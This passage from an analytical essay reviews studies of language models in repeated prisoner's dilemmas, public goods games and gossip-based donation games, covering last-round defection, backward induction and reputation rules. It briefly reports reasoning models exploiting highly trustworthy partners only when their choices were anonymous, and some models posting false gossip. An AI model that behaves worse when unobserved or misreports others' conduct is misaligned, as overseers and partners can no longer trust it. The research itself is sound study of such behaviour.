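The choice of opponents makes this quite likely. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Affonso used thirteen fixed strategies, including always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always defect and random play. As these strategies are usually defined, eight of the thirteen never defect first. A model playing tit-for-tat, unaware of the ending, would still be cooperating with those eight, or 62% of its opponents, in round ten. Most of the others would have given it a reason to retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 56.9% is close to that.

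The reciprocity rates support the same interpretation. Across the whole game, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a partner defected. If it kept to those rates in round ten and 59% of its partners had cooperated in round nine, it would cooperate 56.9% of the time in round ten. The average of 57% may therefore combine almost complete cooperation with cooperative partners and almost complete defection against the rest. Opus 4.6 also retaliated after about 95% of defections across the whole game, which is inconsistent with valuing cooperation unconditionally.

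The approaching end may still have had some effect. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 72.2% of its games in round seven, 62.5% in round eight and 55.6% in round nine. The decline could be early defection by the model or delayed retaliation against opponents such as the random player, and the averages don't show which.

The sample is also small. Affonso's table of cooperation rates gives 72 games for Opus 4.6, so it cooperated in the last round 41 times, and the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 68%. The change between rounds nine and ten is a difference of one game. Affonso's notes on method give only 7 to 20 games per model, but this must be an error, because the larger counts in the table add up exactly to the study's stated total of 7,668 games.

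Affonso also averages over games with different incentives. Four of the ten games are prisoner's dilemmas, where defection is always the better choice in the last round. In the El Farol bar game, players decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded, so the best choice depends on what others do. In the commons dilemma, players harvest from a shared resource that collapses if they take too much, and holding back can be in a player's own interest. The prediction of zero cooperation in round ten doesn't clearly apply to either of these games. Averaging makes Claude's 57% harder to interpret, but not Gemini 3 Pro's 0%, since an average of zero means zero in every game.

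A better measure would be how often each model cooperates in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma when its partner has cooperated in every earlier round. The experiments by Pal and colleagues come close to measuring this.

### Ten-round games between five models

Pal and colleagues took the five models whose strategies they had measured and had them play each other. Each model played every other model and a copy of itself once, for a total of 15 games. The prompt included "The interaction lasts 10 rounds" in one version and "The interaction lasts at least 10 rounds" in the other.

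When the models knew only that the game would last at least ten rounds, they all cooperated in every round. When they knew it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all its games, including the one against itself. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 never defected.

GPT-5 scored 32 points in each of its games against the other models, which scored 27. Defecting in round nine would have gained it nothing against them, since a partner that then retaliated would have left it with 30. When GPT-5 played its copy, each earned 28, and either could have earned 30 by defecting one round sooner. GPT-5's choices therefore show that it recognised the last round, but not whether it could reason back any further.

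The other four models cooperated in all 24 of their last-round choices, but this is weaker evidence than 24 independent choices would be. Nobody defected in the first nine rounds, so each model saw the same history in round ten whoever its partner was, and in effect answered the same prompt six times. Pal and colleagues also used settings that make answers nearly deterministic, so the repeated answers add little evidence.

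In single games where the prompt stated that there would be no further interaction, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o defected in all 50 trials. Both models cooperated in the last round of a ten-round game, even though the payoffs were the same and there would also be no further interaction.

This makes it unlikely that Claude Sonnet 4 simply values cooperation, because it should then have cooperated in the single game too. It might instead value returning a partner's cooperation after nine good rounds, which it has no chance to do in a single game. Or it may have continued the pattern in the history without working out that round ten of ten has no future. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could keep the cooperative history and add a sentence stating that the current round is the last and nothing will follow it. Claude Sonnet 4 should then defect if it had overlooked the ending, but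 still cooperate if it values returning its partner's cooperation.

The prompt made the last round harder to notice because it gave the length of the game near the top and the current round number near the bottom, so the models had to connect the two. It also required a single-character answer with no explanation, so a model without built-in reasoning couldn't work anything out first. GPT-5 could reason internally before answering, and Pal and colleagues set its reasoning effort to high. They list no such setting for the other models.

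Reasoning probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also normally reasons before it answers. The prompt also didn't tell the models to maximise their points. In the earlier experiments, adding that instruction made Claude Sonnet 4 defect from the first round, so its absence here may explain some of the cooperation at the end.

### Why the Gemini results differ

Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in the last round of Pal and colleagues' games, but the later Gemini 3 models always stopped cooperating in the last round of Affonso's. Google may have changed something in training that made the newer models more responsive to the end of a game.

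The prompts also differed in ways that could matter. Affonso's prompt gave the round number and the total together, as in "round 1 of 10", and let the models write before choosing. This may partly explain why GPT-4.1, which has no built-in reasoning, almost never cooperated in Affonso's last round, while GPT-4o always cooperated in the last round of Pal and colleagues' games. But these are different models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt. Running Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro under both prompts would separate the two effects.

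Claude's behavior is less puzzling because it often cooperated in the last round under both prompts. Letting it write out its reasoning did not reliably make it defect, although Sonnet 4.5 defected in many of its games.

### Small models that ignore the last round

Some models may ignore the round number. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Four copies of a model played a ten-round public goods game, each receiving 20 tokens per round. Every token put in the shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so a player lost 0.6 tokens by contributing one.

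In the experiment with people that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' average contribution rose at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. This difference alone doesn't show that the models fail at backward induction, because people's contributions can also fall when they get tired of others contributing less.

Teo therefore tested a smaller set of models more directly, using a prompt that identified the last round. The 32-billion-parameter model kept contributing its usual amount at every randomness setting except one, and Teo treats the exception as noise because it didn't recur.

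The same model did contribute more, by between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens, when the game was described as having a stated chance of continuing than when it was described as having a fixed length. Smaller models and models not trained to follow instructions contributed the same amount either way.

Teo explains this with level-k theory, which sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level-1 players, and so on. In unravelling, each extra step moves the first defection one round earlier. According to Teo, a model recognises the type of game, recalls a level of play that goes with it, and stays at that level, rather than working through the steps during the game.

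This would explain why the 32-billion-parameter model reacted to the type of ending but not to the last round. Zheng, Zhou and Wang found a similar pattern in two Claude models, which cooperated far more under any random ending than under any fixed length. But Teo observed only the models' behavior, so the idea that they recall a level remains a guess.

Teo suggests that larger models may be able to do what these could not, and cites Affonso's results as a sign of this. But size can't be the only factor, because Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, still cooperated in the last round of Pal and colleagues' games. So did Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model than any that Teo tested.

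### Learning to defect earlier

People began to stop cooperating earlier only after many games, so one game may not be a fair test of whether a model would learn to do the same. In *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), every pair among five copies of a model plays a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and then all the pairs play again. For each player in each match, the researchers record the round of its first defection, or 11 if it never defects. If this number falls and settles as the matches go on, they would take that as a sign of learned backward induction.

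In each society, 0%, 40% or 100% of the players are instructed to stay cooperative and resist retaliating. Earlier research with people suggested that a few persistent cooperators can slow the unravelling, and Jung and colleagues use this design to test for the same effect in models. They chose small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which answer directly, and Qwen3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering.

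The information players carry over between matches limits what they could learn. A player sees the history of its current match and anonymous totals of how often players cooperated and defected in earlier matches, but not when the defections happened. If everyone defected only in round ten, 10% of past moves would be defections, but a player couldn't tell from this that it should defect in round nine. The people in Selten and Stoecker's experiment, however, had seen for themselves when each of their partners stopped cooperating.

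Earlier first defections would therefore have another possible explanation. A model that saw more defections in the totals might trust its partners less and defect sooner, without reasoning about the end of the game. Showing the same totals in games with no known ending could test this. If first defections came earlier there too, the cause would be distrust rather than backward induction. Telling players when past defections happened would make the test more like the experiments with people, because a model could then try to defect one round before its partners usually do.

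## Reputation with players who have not met the model before

A player may be able to see how a stranger has treated others. In theory, such records can sustain full cooperation even if no two players ever meet twice. In experiments, however, models cooperated much less with strangers whose past moves they could see than with a partner they played repeatedly. They cooperated more in another set of experiments, where players wrote public messages about each other's conduct.

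### A partner's memory and other people's records

In direct reciprocity, the player who suffered a defection remembers it and punishes the defector. Indirect reciprocity relies on a later partner who was not harmed by the defection, so that partner has to hear about it and be willing to punish the defector.

A model playing with strangers has to use their records, cooperating with those who have cooperated and refusing those who haven't. It also has to protect its own record by behaving better when later partners will find out what it did. If it only used others' records, it would treat its partners sensibly but ruin its own reputation. A model that only protected its own record might cooperate with everyone, including known defectors, who would then have no reason to change.

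### Whether a refusal was deserved

Many studies of reputation use the donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Suppose Ben refuses to help Ana, who has always helped others. Cara later refuses to help Ben.

Suppose Ben refuses to help someone and gets a bad reputation, and Cara then refuses to help Ben. A first-order record contains only what each player did, so Cara's reputation suffers as Ben's did. A second-order record also includes the reputation of the player she refused. Because Ben's was bad, her refusal counts as justified and she keeps her good reputation.

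First-order records therefore discourage punishment. If Cara expects to lose later help by refusing Ben, she does better to help him, and Ben gets away with what he did to Ana. With a second-order record, Cara can refuse Ben without losing later help, but observers need more information. An observer must know Ben's reputation to judge Cara, and his reputation depends on whether Ana deserved help, which depends on how she treated others.

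*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) describes four well-known rules for assigning reputations. Under all four, helping someone with a good reputation is good and refusing to help them is bad. The rules differ in how they judge helping or refusing someone with a bad reputation.

| Rule | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
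|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Image scoring is the only first-order rule of the four. Stern judging reverses both of its verdicts.

### New partners with visible records

Tewolde and colleagues gave their six models a new, randomly chosen partner in every round and again told them that there was an 80% chance of another round. In one version, the models saw what their partner had done in the last three rounds. In the other, they also saw a nested list of the records of their partner's earlier partners and of those players' partners. The scores below again run from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

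| Game | Single game | Same partner | New partners, basic records | New partners, fuller records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Basic records were about half as effective as a returning partner, and had no effect in the traveller's dilemma. Part of the problem was again the first move, before anyone had a record to react to. All the models except the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash free-rode or undercut in 50 to 100% of their first moves in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. The Gemini versions had earned the most with a returning partner but earned the least among strangers, possibly because they cooperated at first and the others took advantage.

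The lower scores with fuller records are surprising because the theory depends on the extra information. To prove that reputation can sustain cooperation, Tewolde and colleagues use a rule under which a player loses its good standing only if it fails to cooperate when all its partners are in good standing. Players can't apply this rule without knowing about their partners' partners.

Most of the drop in cooperation with fuller records came from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers also tried other record lengths and continuation probabilities, and fuller records produced more cooperation than basic ones in two of the five settings. The models may just have had trouble using the nested lists. Tewolde and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that people, too, rely mostly on first-order information.

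They also cite an experiment in which people gave more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity, the opposite of what the models did. But that experiment tested whether people who had received help would then help someone else, which doesn't require any record of the person they help.

### Why a good record earned less cooperation than no record

The models cooperated less with players who had cooperated in the previous round than with players who had no record. They did use the records to punish, defecting 80 to 100% of the time against players who had just defected.

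The timing of the comparison may explain this. Everyone started at the same time, so players lacked a record only in the first round. Anything that reduced cooperation over time, such as a few early defections followed by retaliation, would make later partners look badly treated even if they had behaved well. A player who cooperated in the most recent round may also have defected in one of the two rounds before it, which the models could see.

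The models may also have been less willing to trust strangers once they had seen some defect. In the reputation games, 58% of their written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, a higher share than in any other condition. Alternatively, they may have seen a cooperative record as a sign that the partner was safe to exploit. An experimenter could separate these explanations by introducing new players in round ten, when some existing players have good records. If the models still preferred the newcomers, timing could not be the reason.

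In the prisoner's dilemma with basic records, the models cooperated more when another round was less likely: 54% of the time at a continuation probability of 0.7, 41% at 0.8 and 32% at 0.9. This is odd, because a lower chance of another round should make a good reputation less valuable. A decline in cooperation over time might explain this result too.

These percentages give more weight to early rounds when the continuation probability is low. If the models had ignored the stated probability and cooperated 75% of the time in the first three rounds and 12% of the time after that, the scoring method would have given 54%, 44% and 33%, close to the actual results. With fuller records, the rates were 47%, 36% and 41%, with no steady trend.

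Tewolde and colleagues also report more cooperation with shorter records, but this may be chance. In each version of the reputation game, scores were lower with three rounds of history, the standard setting, than with either two or four. The same was true with a returning partner.

### Gossip in endless and finite games

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, replaced records of past moves with gossip. In their system, ALIGN, nine copies of a model play a donation game in which the donor can give up 1 unit to give the recipient 5. Players alternate between the donor and recipient roles, and no two players meet twice. After each decision, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors can read every message before deciding whether to donate.

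The researchers told the models to be self-interested, rational and far-sighted. In the endless version, each later round counts for slightly less than the one before, by a discount factor g of 0.99. A donor who helps pays c now, receives b in its next turn as recipient, pays c again after that, and so on. If everyone keeps helping, the donor's total is

−c + gb − g²c + g³b − … = (gb − c)/(1 − g²).

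A donor who refuses, and whom nobody helps again, gets 0. Helping is therefore worthwhile when g ≥ c/b, which is only 0.2 here.

Without gossip, later partners can't find out what a donor did, so a donor who wants only points should refuse. If players know which round is last, backward induction makes refusing throughout the only equilibrium, even when everyone can see every decision. Cooperation should therefore appear only when the game is endless and players gossip. The endless and fixed-length versions both ran for 36 donation decisions, so the models' behaviour could differ between them only because of how the prompt described the ending.

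| Model | Group | Endless, no gossip | Endless, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | Reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% | 0% |
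| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Six of the eight models never helped in the endless game without gossip, but every model helped at least 60% of the time when gossip was included. This is good evidence that models respond to whether later partners will hear about a defection, although the models had read in the prompt that future players might act on the gossip.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more sensitive than chat models to whether cooperation raises their payoff, rather than inherently less cooperative. In the endless game with gossip, reasoning models helped 85% of the time on average and chat models 87%. With a known end, reasoning models helped less than 1% of the time on average and chat models about 38%.

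The chat models' cooperation in the game with a known end comes from only two models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. In a five-player prisoner's dilemma version, Llama stopped cooperating altogether when the end was known, while GPT-4o mini still cooperated 84% of the time. So it seems to be mainly GPT-4o mini that cooperates when it has nothing to gain. The division into chat and reasoning models is also questionable, because two of the "reasoning" models are labelled Instruct, which developers usually use for models without built-in reasoning.

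Zhu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning switched on and off, which allows a cleaner comparison. The model never helped in the donation game with a known end, with or without reasoning. In the endless prisoner's dilemma with gossip, where cooperation could benefit the model, reasoning raised its cooperation rate from 68% to 100%.

GPT-4o mini cooperated in 91% of its moves in the endless prisoner's dilemma without gossip, where no later partner could learn what it had done. Gossip raised this only to 95%. So although the hope that others will reciprocate for a while can justify cooperating before a known end, it doesn't explain this model's play.

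The models, especially the reasoning models, also generally cooperated more when the researchers raised the discount factor, which gives future payoffs more weight. Theory predicts this increase, but it does not predict the trend in the prisoner's dilemma with visible records.

### What the messages add

The proof that gossip can sustain cooperation has the same problem that Cara faced. Zhu and colleagues assume that donors help anyone with no reported defections and refuse everyone else, while recipients report only what the donor did. A donor who refused a known defector would therefore get a bad report too and lose all later help. With a discount factor above 0.2, the donor would do better to help the defector, so the threat of punishment isn't credible.

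The conclusion still holds if players follow a harsher rule, under which everyone stops helping as soon as anyone gets a bad report. It could also hold if recipients explained in their messages that a refusal was deserved, which they can do in ordinary language.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a single digit, 1 or 0, to test whether language mattered. Cooperation fell sharply when the players had no agreed meaning for the digits. Several models still cooperated less than with full messages even when told that 1 was positive and 0 was negative. The extra words seem to have helped, but this test doesn't show whether they helped by explaining why a refusal was deserved.

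Nothing in the game directly rewards a recipient for honest gossip, because its message affects the donor's future and not the recipient's. Some messages were plainly false. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a defector for cooperating, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct condemned a cooperator for defecting. These may have been mistakes rather than attempts to deceive.

Cooperation often continued despite bad information. When the researchers added a player who always defected and never posted messages, the others helped it less as reports about it accumulated. The researchers also added pairs of attackers who always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. Most models still earned more than the attackers, partly because they checked the accusations against their own experience.

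The models cooperated far more in ALIGN than in the games with visible records. In the endless prisoner's dilemma with gossip, o4-mini cooperated 95% of the time, compared with 41% across the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested with basic records. But gossip was only one of several differences:

- ALIGN's players were copies of one model, while Tewolde and colleagues mixed different models.
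- A cooperative move gave the partner five times what it cost in ALIGN, and only twice what it cost in the other experiment.
- Later rounds counted for much more in ALIGN, with a discount factor of 0.99 instead of a continuation probability of 0.8.
- ALIGN's players could read the whole message log, not just three rounds of history.

Any of these could have raised cooperation. Adding gossip to Tewolde and colleagues' games and changing nothing else would show how much the messages contribute.

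### Responding to a score and to being observed

Jung and colleagues tested the two abilities separately. They had small open models play single prisoner's dilemmas against strangers with a public score between −5 and +5. The score was a first-order record that rose by a point for each past cooperation and fell by a point for each defection. In half of the trials, they told the model in the prompt that its choice would change its own score and be visible to future opponents. In the other half, the choice was anonymous.

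The researchers measured the response to a partner's score by subtracting the cooperation rate with low-scoring partners (−3 or below) from the rate with high-scoring partners (+3 or above). They measured the response to being observed by subtracting the cooperation rate in anonymous trials from the rate in public trials.

| Models | Response to a partner's score | Response to being observed |
|---|---|---|
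| Three reasoning models | 53 percentage points | 12 percentage points |
| Two instruction-tuned models | 37 percentage points | 4 percentage points |

Both groups paid much more attention to the partner's reputation than to their own. A player who cares only about points should do the opposite, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Cooperating also adds the same point to the model's own score whether the partner's reputation is good or bad. The models therefore seem to have followed something like a rule of treating good players well, without working out what it would earn them.

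These models may still be able to guard a reputation, even though they responded weakly to being observed. The prompt mentioned future opponents, but each trial was a single game, so a model that took the game literally had no later earnings to protect.

When their choices were anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with a perfect score of +5 than against those with +4. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models were exploiting highly trustworthy partners when doing so couldn't damage their own reputation.

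When they had no information about their partner, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the instruction-tuned models 20%. These rates come from only ten control trials, so they are a poor guide to how the models treat strangers in general.

### Models as judges of other players

A model may also have to decide what reputation someone else deserves, as ALIGN's recipients do when they write a message. Pires and colleagues gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of a donor helping or refusing to help a recipient. The prompt included the recipient's current reputation, and the model had to rate the donor as good or bad.

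Nearly all the models rated helping a good recipient as good and refusing one as bad. Most also rated helping a bad recipient as good, but their ratings of refusing one varied. Many fell between image scoring, under which that refusal is bad, and simple standing, under which it is justified. Newer and larger models in the same family tended to be closer to simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging.

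To see how such judgements would affect cooperation, the researchers simulated 100 players who could always help, never help, or help only those with a good reputation. Players tended to copy strategies that earned more. Recipients gained five times what helpers gave up, and everyone had the same opinion of each player.

| Rule for assigning reputations | Share of cooperation |
|---|---|
| Stern judging | 96% |
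| Simple standing | 75% |
| Image scoring | 51% |
| Shunning | 24% |

Most models judged too leniently by this measure. Under simple standing, a player who helps known defectors keeps a good reputation, so defectors can go on receiving help. Stern judging prevents this by giving players who help defectors a bad reputation.

GPT-4o's judgements looked close to simple standing when the recipient was bad, but it sometimes gave a good rating to donors who refused to help a good recipient. Cooperation was low in simulations based on its judgements because this leniency let players refuse to help someone who deserved it and still receive help later.

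However, stricter judgement can fail when players hold separate opinions instead of sharing one. In that case, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's judgements fell almost to zero. Suppose Cara refuses to cooperate with Ben, and two observers disagree about him. A stern judge who thinks Ben is bad approves of Cara's refusal, while one who thinks he is good condemns it, so the observers now disagree about Cara too. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgements, which were close to image scoring, led to only moderate cooperation, but it fell much less when opinions differed. An image scorer looks only at what Cara did, so disagreements about Ben don't affect how she is judged.

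Asking the models for more cooperation didn't reliably produce better rules. When the researchers told four of them that their ratings could influence other people's choices and that their goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring, which produces less cooperation than simple standing when everyone shares the same opinions. Telling the models to consider whether a rating rewarded cooperation and discouraged defection made them less willing to rate defectors as good.

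Nearly all the models also judged donors somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background the names suggested, though the situation in which someone asked for help mattered more. Two players with the same history could therefore end up with different reputations.

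## Whether having no time to repair a reputation is a reason to cooperate

Game theorists usually argue that a player has less reason to cooperate near the end of a repeated game. They value a partner's trust for the cooperation it brings in later rounds, so a player with few rounds left has little to lose by damaging it. A player might draw the opposite conclusion from the same short future, reasoning that it should cooperate because defecting would destroy its partner's trust and too few rounds remain to win it back.

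### The missing premise

The argument for cooperating has two premises:

- Defecting now damages the partner's trust.
- Restoring that trust takes several rounds, and fewer than that remain.

A game theorist can accept both premises and still recommend defection, because neither implies that the player loses anything by ending the game with trust broken. A scratch on a rental car matters on the last day if the company will inspect the car, but not if the company is about to scrap it. The argument also needs the premise that broken trust still does harm after the last round.

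### A worked case

In a hypothetical game, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both players know how long the game will last. The partner cooperates unless the player defects, in which case it defects for the next three rounds and then cooperates again. The player is considering a single defection now and would otherwise cooperate whenever the partner does.

As with grim trigger, defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every punished round that is played, because the player's best move in those rounds is also to defect.

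Now suppose the player's record carries over to other games, where the player loses 5 points if this game ends before the partner has forgiven it.

| Rounds left after this one | Gain from defecting | Loss without a lasting record | Loss with a lasting record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

A player with a lasting record should cooperate throughout. Otherwise, the loss shrinks as the end approaches, so the player should cooperate when two or more rounds remain after the current one, is indifferent when one remains, and should defect in the last round.

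Even then, the loss from defecting peaks at 9 points with two rounds left and falls to 5 in the last round, less than the 6 points lost early in the game. Any penalty above 2 points for having a defection on record makes cooperation worthwhile in the last round. But the penalty would have to exceed 6 points for a last-round defection to lose more than an early one. Anyone who thinks that running out of time strengthens the case for cooperating has to believe the penalty is that large.

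The argument still fails if repair is harder. Suppose there is no lasting record, and the partner forgives only after the player has cooperated in three rounds while being punished. Each of those rounds earns the player 1 point less than defecting would (0 instead of 1), and each later round of restored cooperation earns it 2 points more than continued punishment would. Repair is therefore worth attempting only with five or more rounds left. A player who defects with that many rounds left and then repairs its reputation loses 9 points over those rounds. With four rounds left, repair is no longer worthwhile, but the player loses only 8 points because fewer rounds remain.

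One selfish version of the argument works without a record. A player who plans to exploit the partner in the last round needs the partner to be cooperating by then. If the player defects with three rounds left in the original case, the punishment covers the last round too, and the player loses 8 points instead of the usual 6. So the player should cooperate because there is no time to repair the trust, but only so that it can exploit the partner in the last round.

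A player who also cares about the partner has a coherent reason to be more careful near the end. A defection takes 3 points from a cooperating partner. The player can make up for this by cooperating while the partner punishes it, since the partner then earns 5 points instead of 3 in each round, and two such rounds more than cover the loss. After the last round, the player can no longer do this. This reason doesn't apply to a player who cares only about its own points.

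### When the last round is hidden, recorded, random or too late

If nobody will see the last move, even the first premise fails, because a defection that nobody sees can't damage trust. The partner still loses 3 points, so a player who cares about the partner has as much reason to cooperate as before. A player who cooperates in this case is probably not protecting a reputation.

A public record can give a player a reason to cooperate even in the last round with a partner, because other people will act on what they read about that round. If a later partner reads the record with probability q, the expected loss from defecting is 5q, and cooperating is the better choice when q is above 0.4. The repair argument is sound in this case, but it has become a version of the standard argument that players cooperate because of the effect on later games.

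When the game ends at random, the player can't know whether there will be time to repair a reputation. If another round follows with probability d, the player in the original worked case loses an average of 2(d + d² + d³) points to punishment. The game lasts long enough for the partner to forgive with probability d³, so a lasting record adds 5(1 − d³) to the expected loss.

| Chance of another round | Expected loss without a lasting record | Expected loss with a lasting record |
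|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 5.6 |

Without a record that outlasts the match, a player who gains 2 points by defecting should stop cooperating when d falls below about 0.54. With such a record, a shorter game means less punishment for defecting but a greater risk of ending with a bad reputation. These effects almost cancel, so cooperating at every stopping probability would make sense. GPT-4o mini cooperated almost every time when games had a 75% chance of stopping after each round, but its prompt mentioned no such record.

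People facing a random ending seem instead to treat a suspected last round as an opportunity to defect. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), people played against a computer that they knew would follow grim trigger, and only 1–3% of them made choices perfectly consistent with rational play. An earlier version (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2022) describes "sniping", in which people defect in the round they guess will be the last. They did it more as they gained experience, even though guessing doesn't help, because the chance of another round never changes.

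An accidental defection is the hardest case for the repair argument. Suppose the player defects by mistake with two rounds left. The game will end before the partner forgives it, so the 5 points are lost regardless of what the player does next. Unless further defections make the record worse, a player who cooperated only to avoid irreparable damage no longer has a reason to cooperate. A player who wanted to make amends would cooperate in both remaining rounds, giving up 1 point each time so that the partner gets 4 more than it would from mutual defection.

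### Written scenarios with and without a future

*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) was an early attempt to test whether models care about how much time is left. It used stories instead of payoff tables, with 786 scenarios written by either paid contributors or one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. They covered dividing something with another person, responding to a stingy offer, punishing a broken agreement, and the prisoner's dilemma. In one, the only two car makers in a town each decide whether to keep prices high or undercut the other.

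The researchers turned the scenarios into multiple-choice questions and compared three versions. One described the interaction as a single encounter, another as repeated without end, and the third left this open. For the car makers, the single-encounter version added that one company was moving to a neighbouring town the next year and that the two would never compete again. The repeated version added that they would face similar decisions in future.

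The description made no significant difference in any model or game, which surprised the researchers. The larger GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions tended to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma regardless. They could also defect, since the largest one cooperated considerably less when told to act as a game theorist.

This result is weak evidence that the models ignored the future, because the scenarios were often flawed. Chan and colleagues rejected 34 of the 80 prisoner's dilemmas that people wrote. They hired three people to check each of the model-written ones, but when they rechecked a sample of 20, they disagreed with the checkers' verdict on 85%. If many of the scenarios weren't prisoner's dilemmas, the models had no reason to treat a single encounter differently from repeated ones.

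Some of the added sentences also changed more than the number of meetings. In a scenario about punishing a burglar, the single-encounter version describes him as frightened and unlikely to steal again, while in the repeated version he intends to keep stealing. His intentions are a reason to punish him differently in the two versions, whether or not the police expect to see him again. In the scenario about car makers, "never again" only starts next year, so they still have months to retaliate.

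Stories also make it harder than payoff tables do to rule out concern for reputation. Even if two companies in a small town will never deal with each other again, their customers, suppliers and neighbours may hear what they did. A model that kept cooperating could have been responding to that. In experiments by Pal and colleagues, the later models Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 did react when a bare payoff game ruled out further interaction.

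To study the reasons behind the advice, Chan and colleagues held 36 conversations with text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model. They asked it to advise someone in the story and didn't say whether the two sides would meet again. The model first gave cooperative advice in 29 conversations. The researchers then argued against each recommendation, and the model changed its advice in 12 of the 36 conversations. It tended to keep cooperative advice even when told that the other side was an enemy or couldn't be trusted.

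The model's usual justifications were generosity, the other side's welfare, guilt about having harmed them, goodwill and reputation. Chan and colleagues point out that a good relationship matters strategically only if the two sides meet again, so the model seems to have assumed that they would. This is plausible for goodwill, but generosity and guilt don't require another meeting, and reputation requires only that somebody hears what the model did. The researchers don't list a lack of time for repair among the usual reasons, and it would have been a strange one, since nothing in the conversations suggested that time was short.

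### What later models have written

Later models have explained their moves in games where they knew how much time was left, or at least the odds of the game ending. None of the explanations printed in these studies gives the lack of time to repair trust as a reason for cooperating, and none of the studies isolates that motive.

The clearest statement about repair comes from a model that cooperated because it had plenty of time, rather than none, to repair the relationship. De Melo and colleagues had models play twenty rounds against scripted partners and explain every choice. In one game, Gemini 3 defected in the first round while its partner cooperated, and the partner then displayed an angry face. Gemini expected retaliation but cooperated in round two. It wrote that "there are 19 rounds remaining" and that a lower payoff now was worth risking for stable cooperation later.

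That is good reasoning with these payoffs, which were 7, 5, 3 and 2. Each is 2 points higher than in the worked case, so the gains and losses are the same. With five rounds left, even a partner who demanded three rounds of amends would be worth winning back. GPT-5.2 made part of this calculation in the same situation, noting that it would lose only 1 point if it were exploited for one round. Claude 4.6 called its cooperation an "olive branch" and a signal of remorse, and didn't mention the time left in the printed part of its explanation.

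In round twenty, Claude 4.6 always cooperated with partners who had played generously, and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated with generous partners who had been introduced as cooperative. With those introduced as competitive, it cooperated more when their facial expressions had been friendly. Gemini's reputation was equally at stake with all of these partners, so its choices seem to have depended on what it thought of them. The paper prints explanations only from earlier rounds, so Claude's reasons for cooperating at the end are unclear. In another study, according to Affonso, Claude models referred to fairness and mutual benefit in their last-round reasoning.

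GPT-4o mini came closest to the repair argument in the tournaments of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. In a match with a 25% chance of stopping after each round, it wrote that cooperating might be beneficial "to maintain a positive score in case the match ends soon". This treats a short future as a reason to cooperate, but the reason it gave was about its score rather than its reputation, and defecting in the last round would have raised that score. When the chance of stopping was 75%, the same model wrote that cooperation could build trust "if the game continues", which is the ordinary reason for cooperating, though the game was unlikely to continue.

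Gemini 2.5 Flash made a more revealing mistake at 75%. In the only cooperative explanation in the researchers' sample that mentioned time, it estimated that the match would last four rounds, when the average was 1.33. It then reasoned from that overestimate in the standard way.

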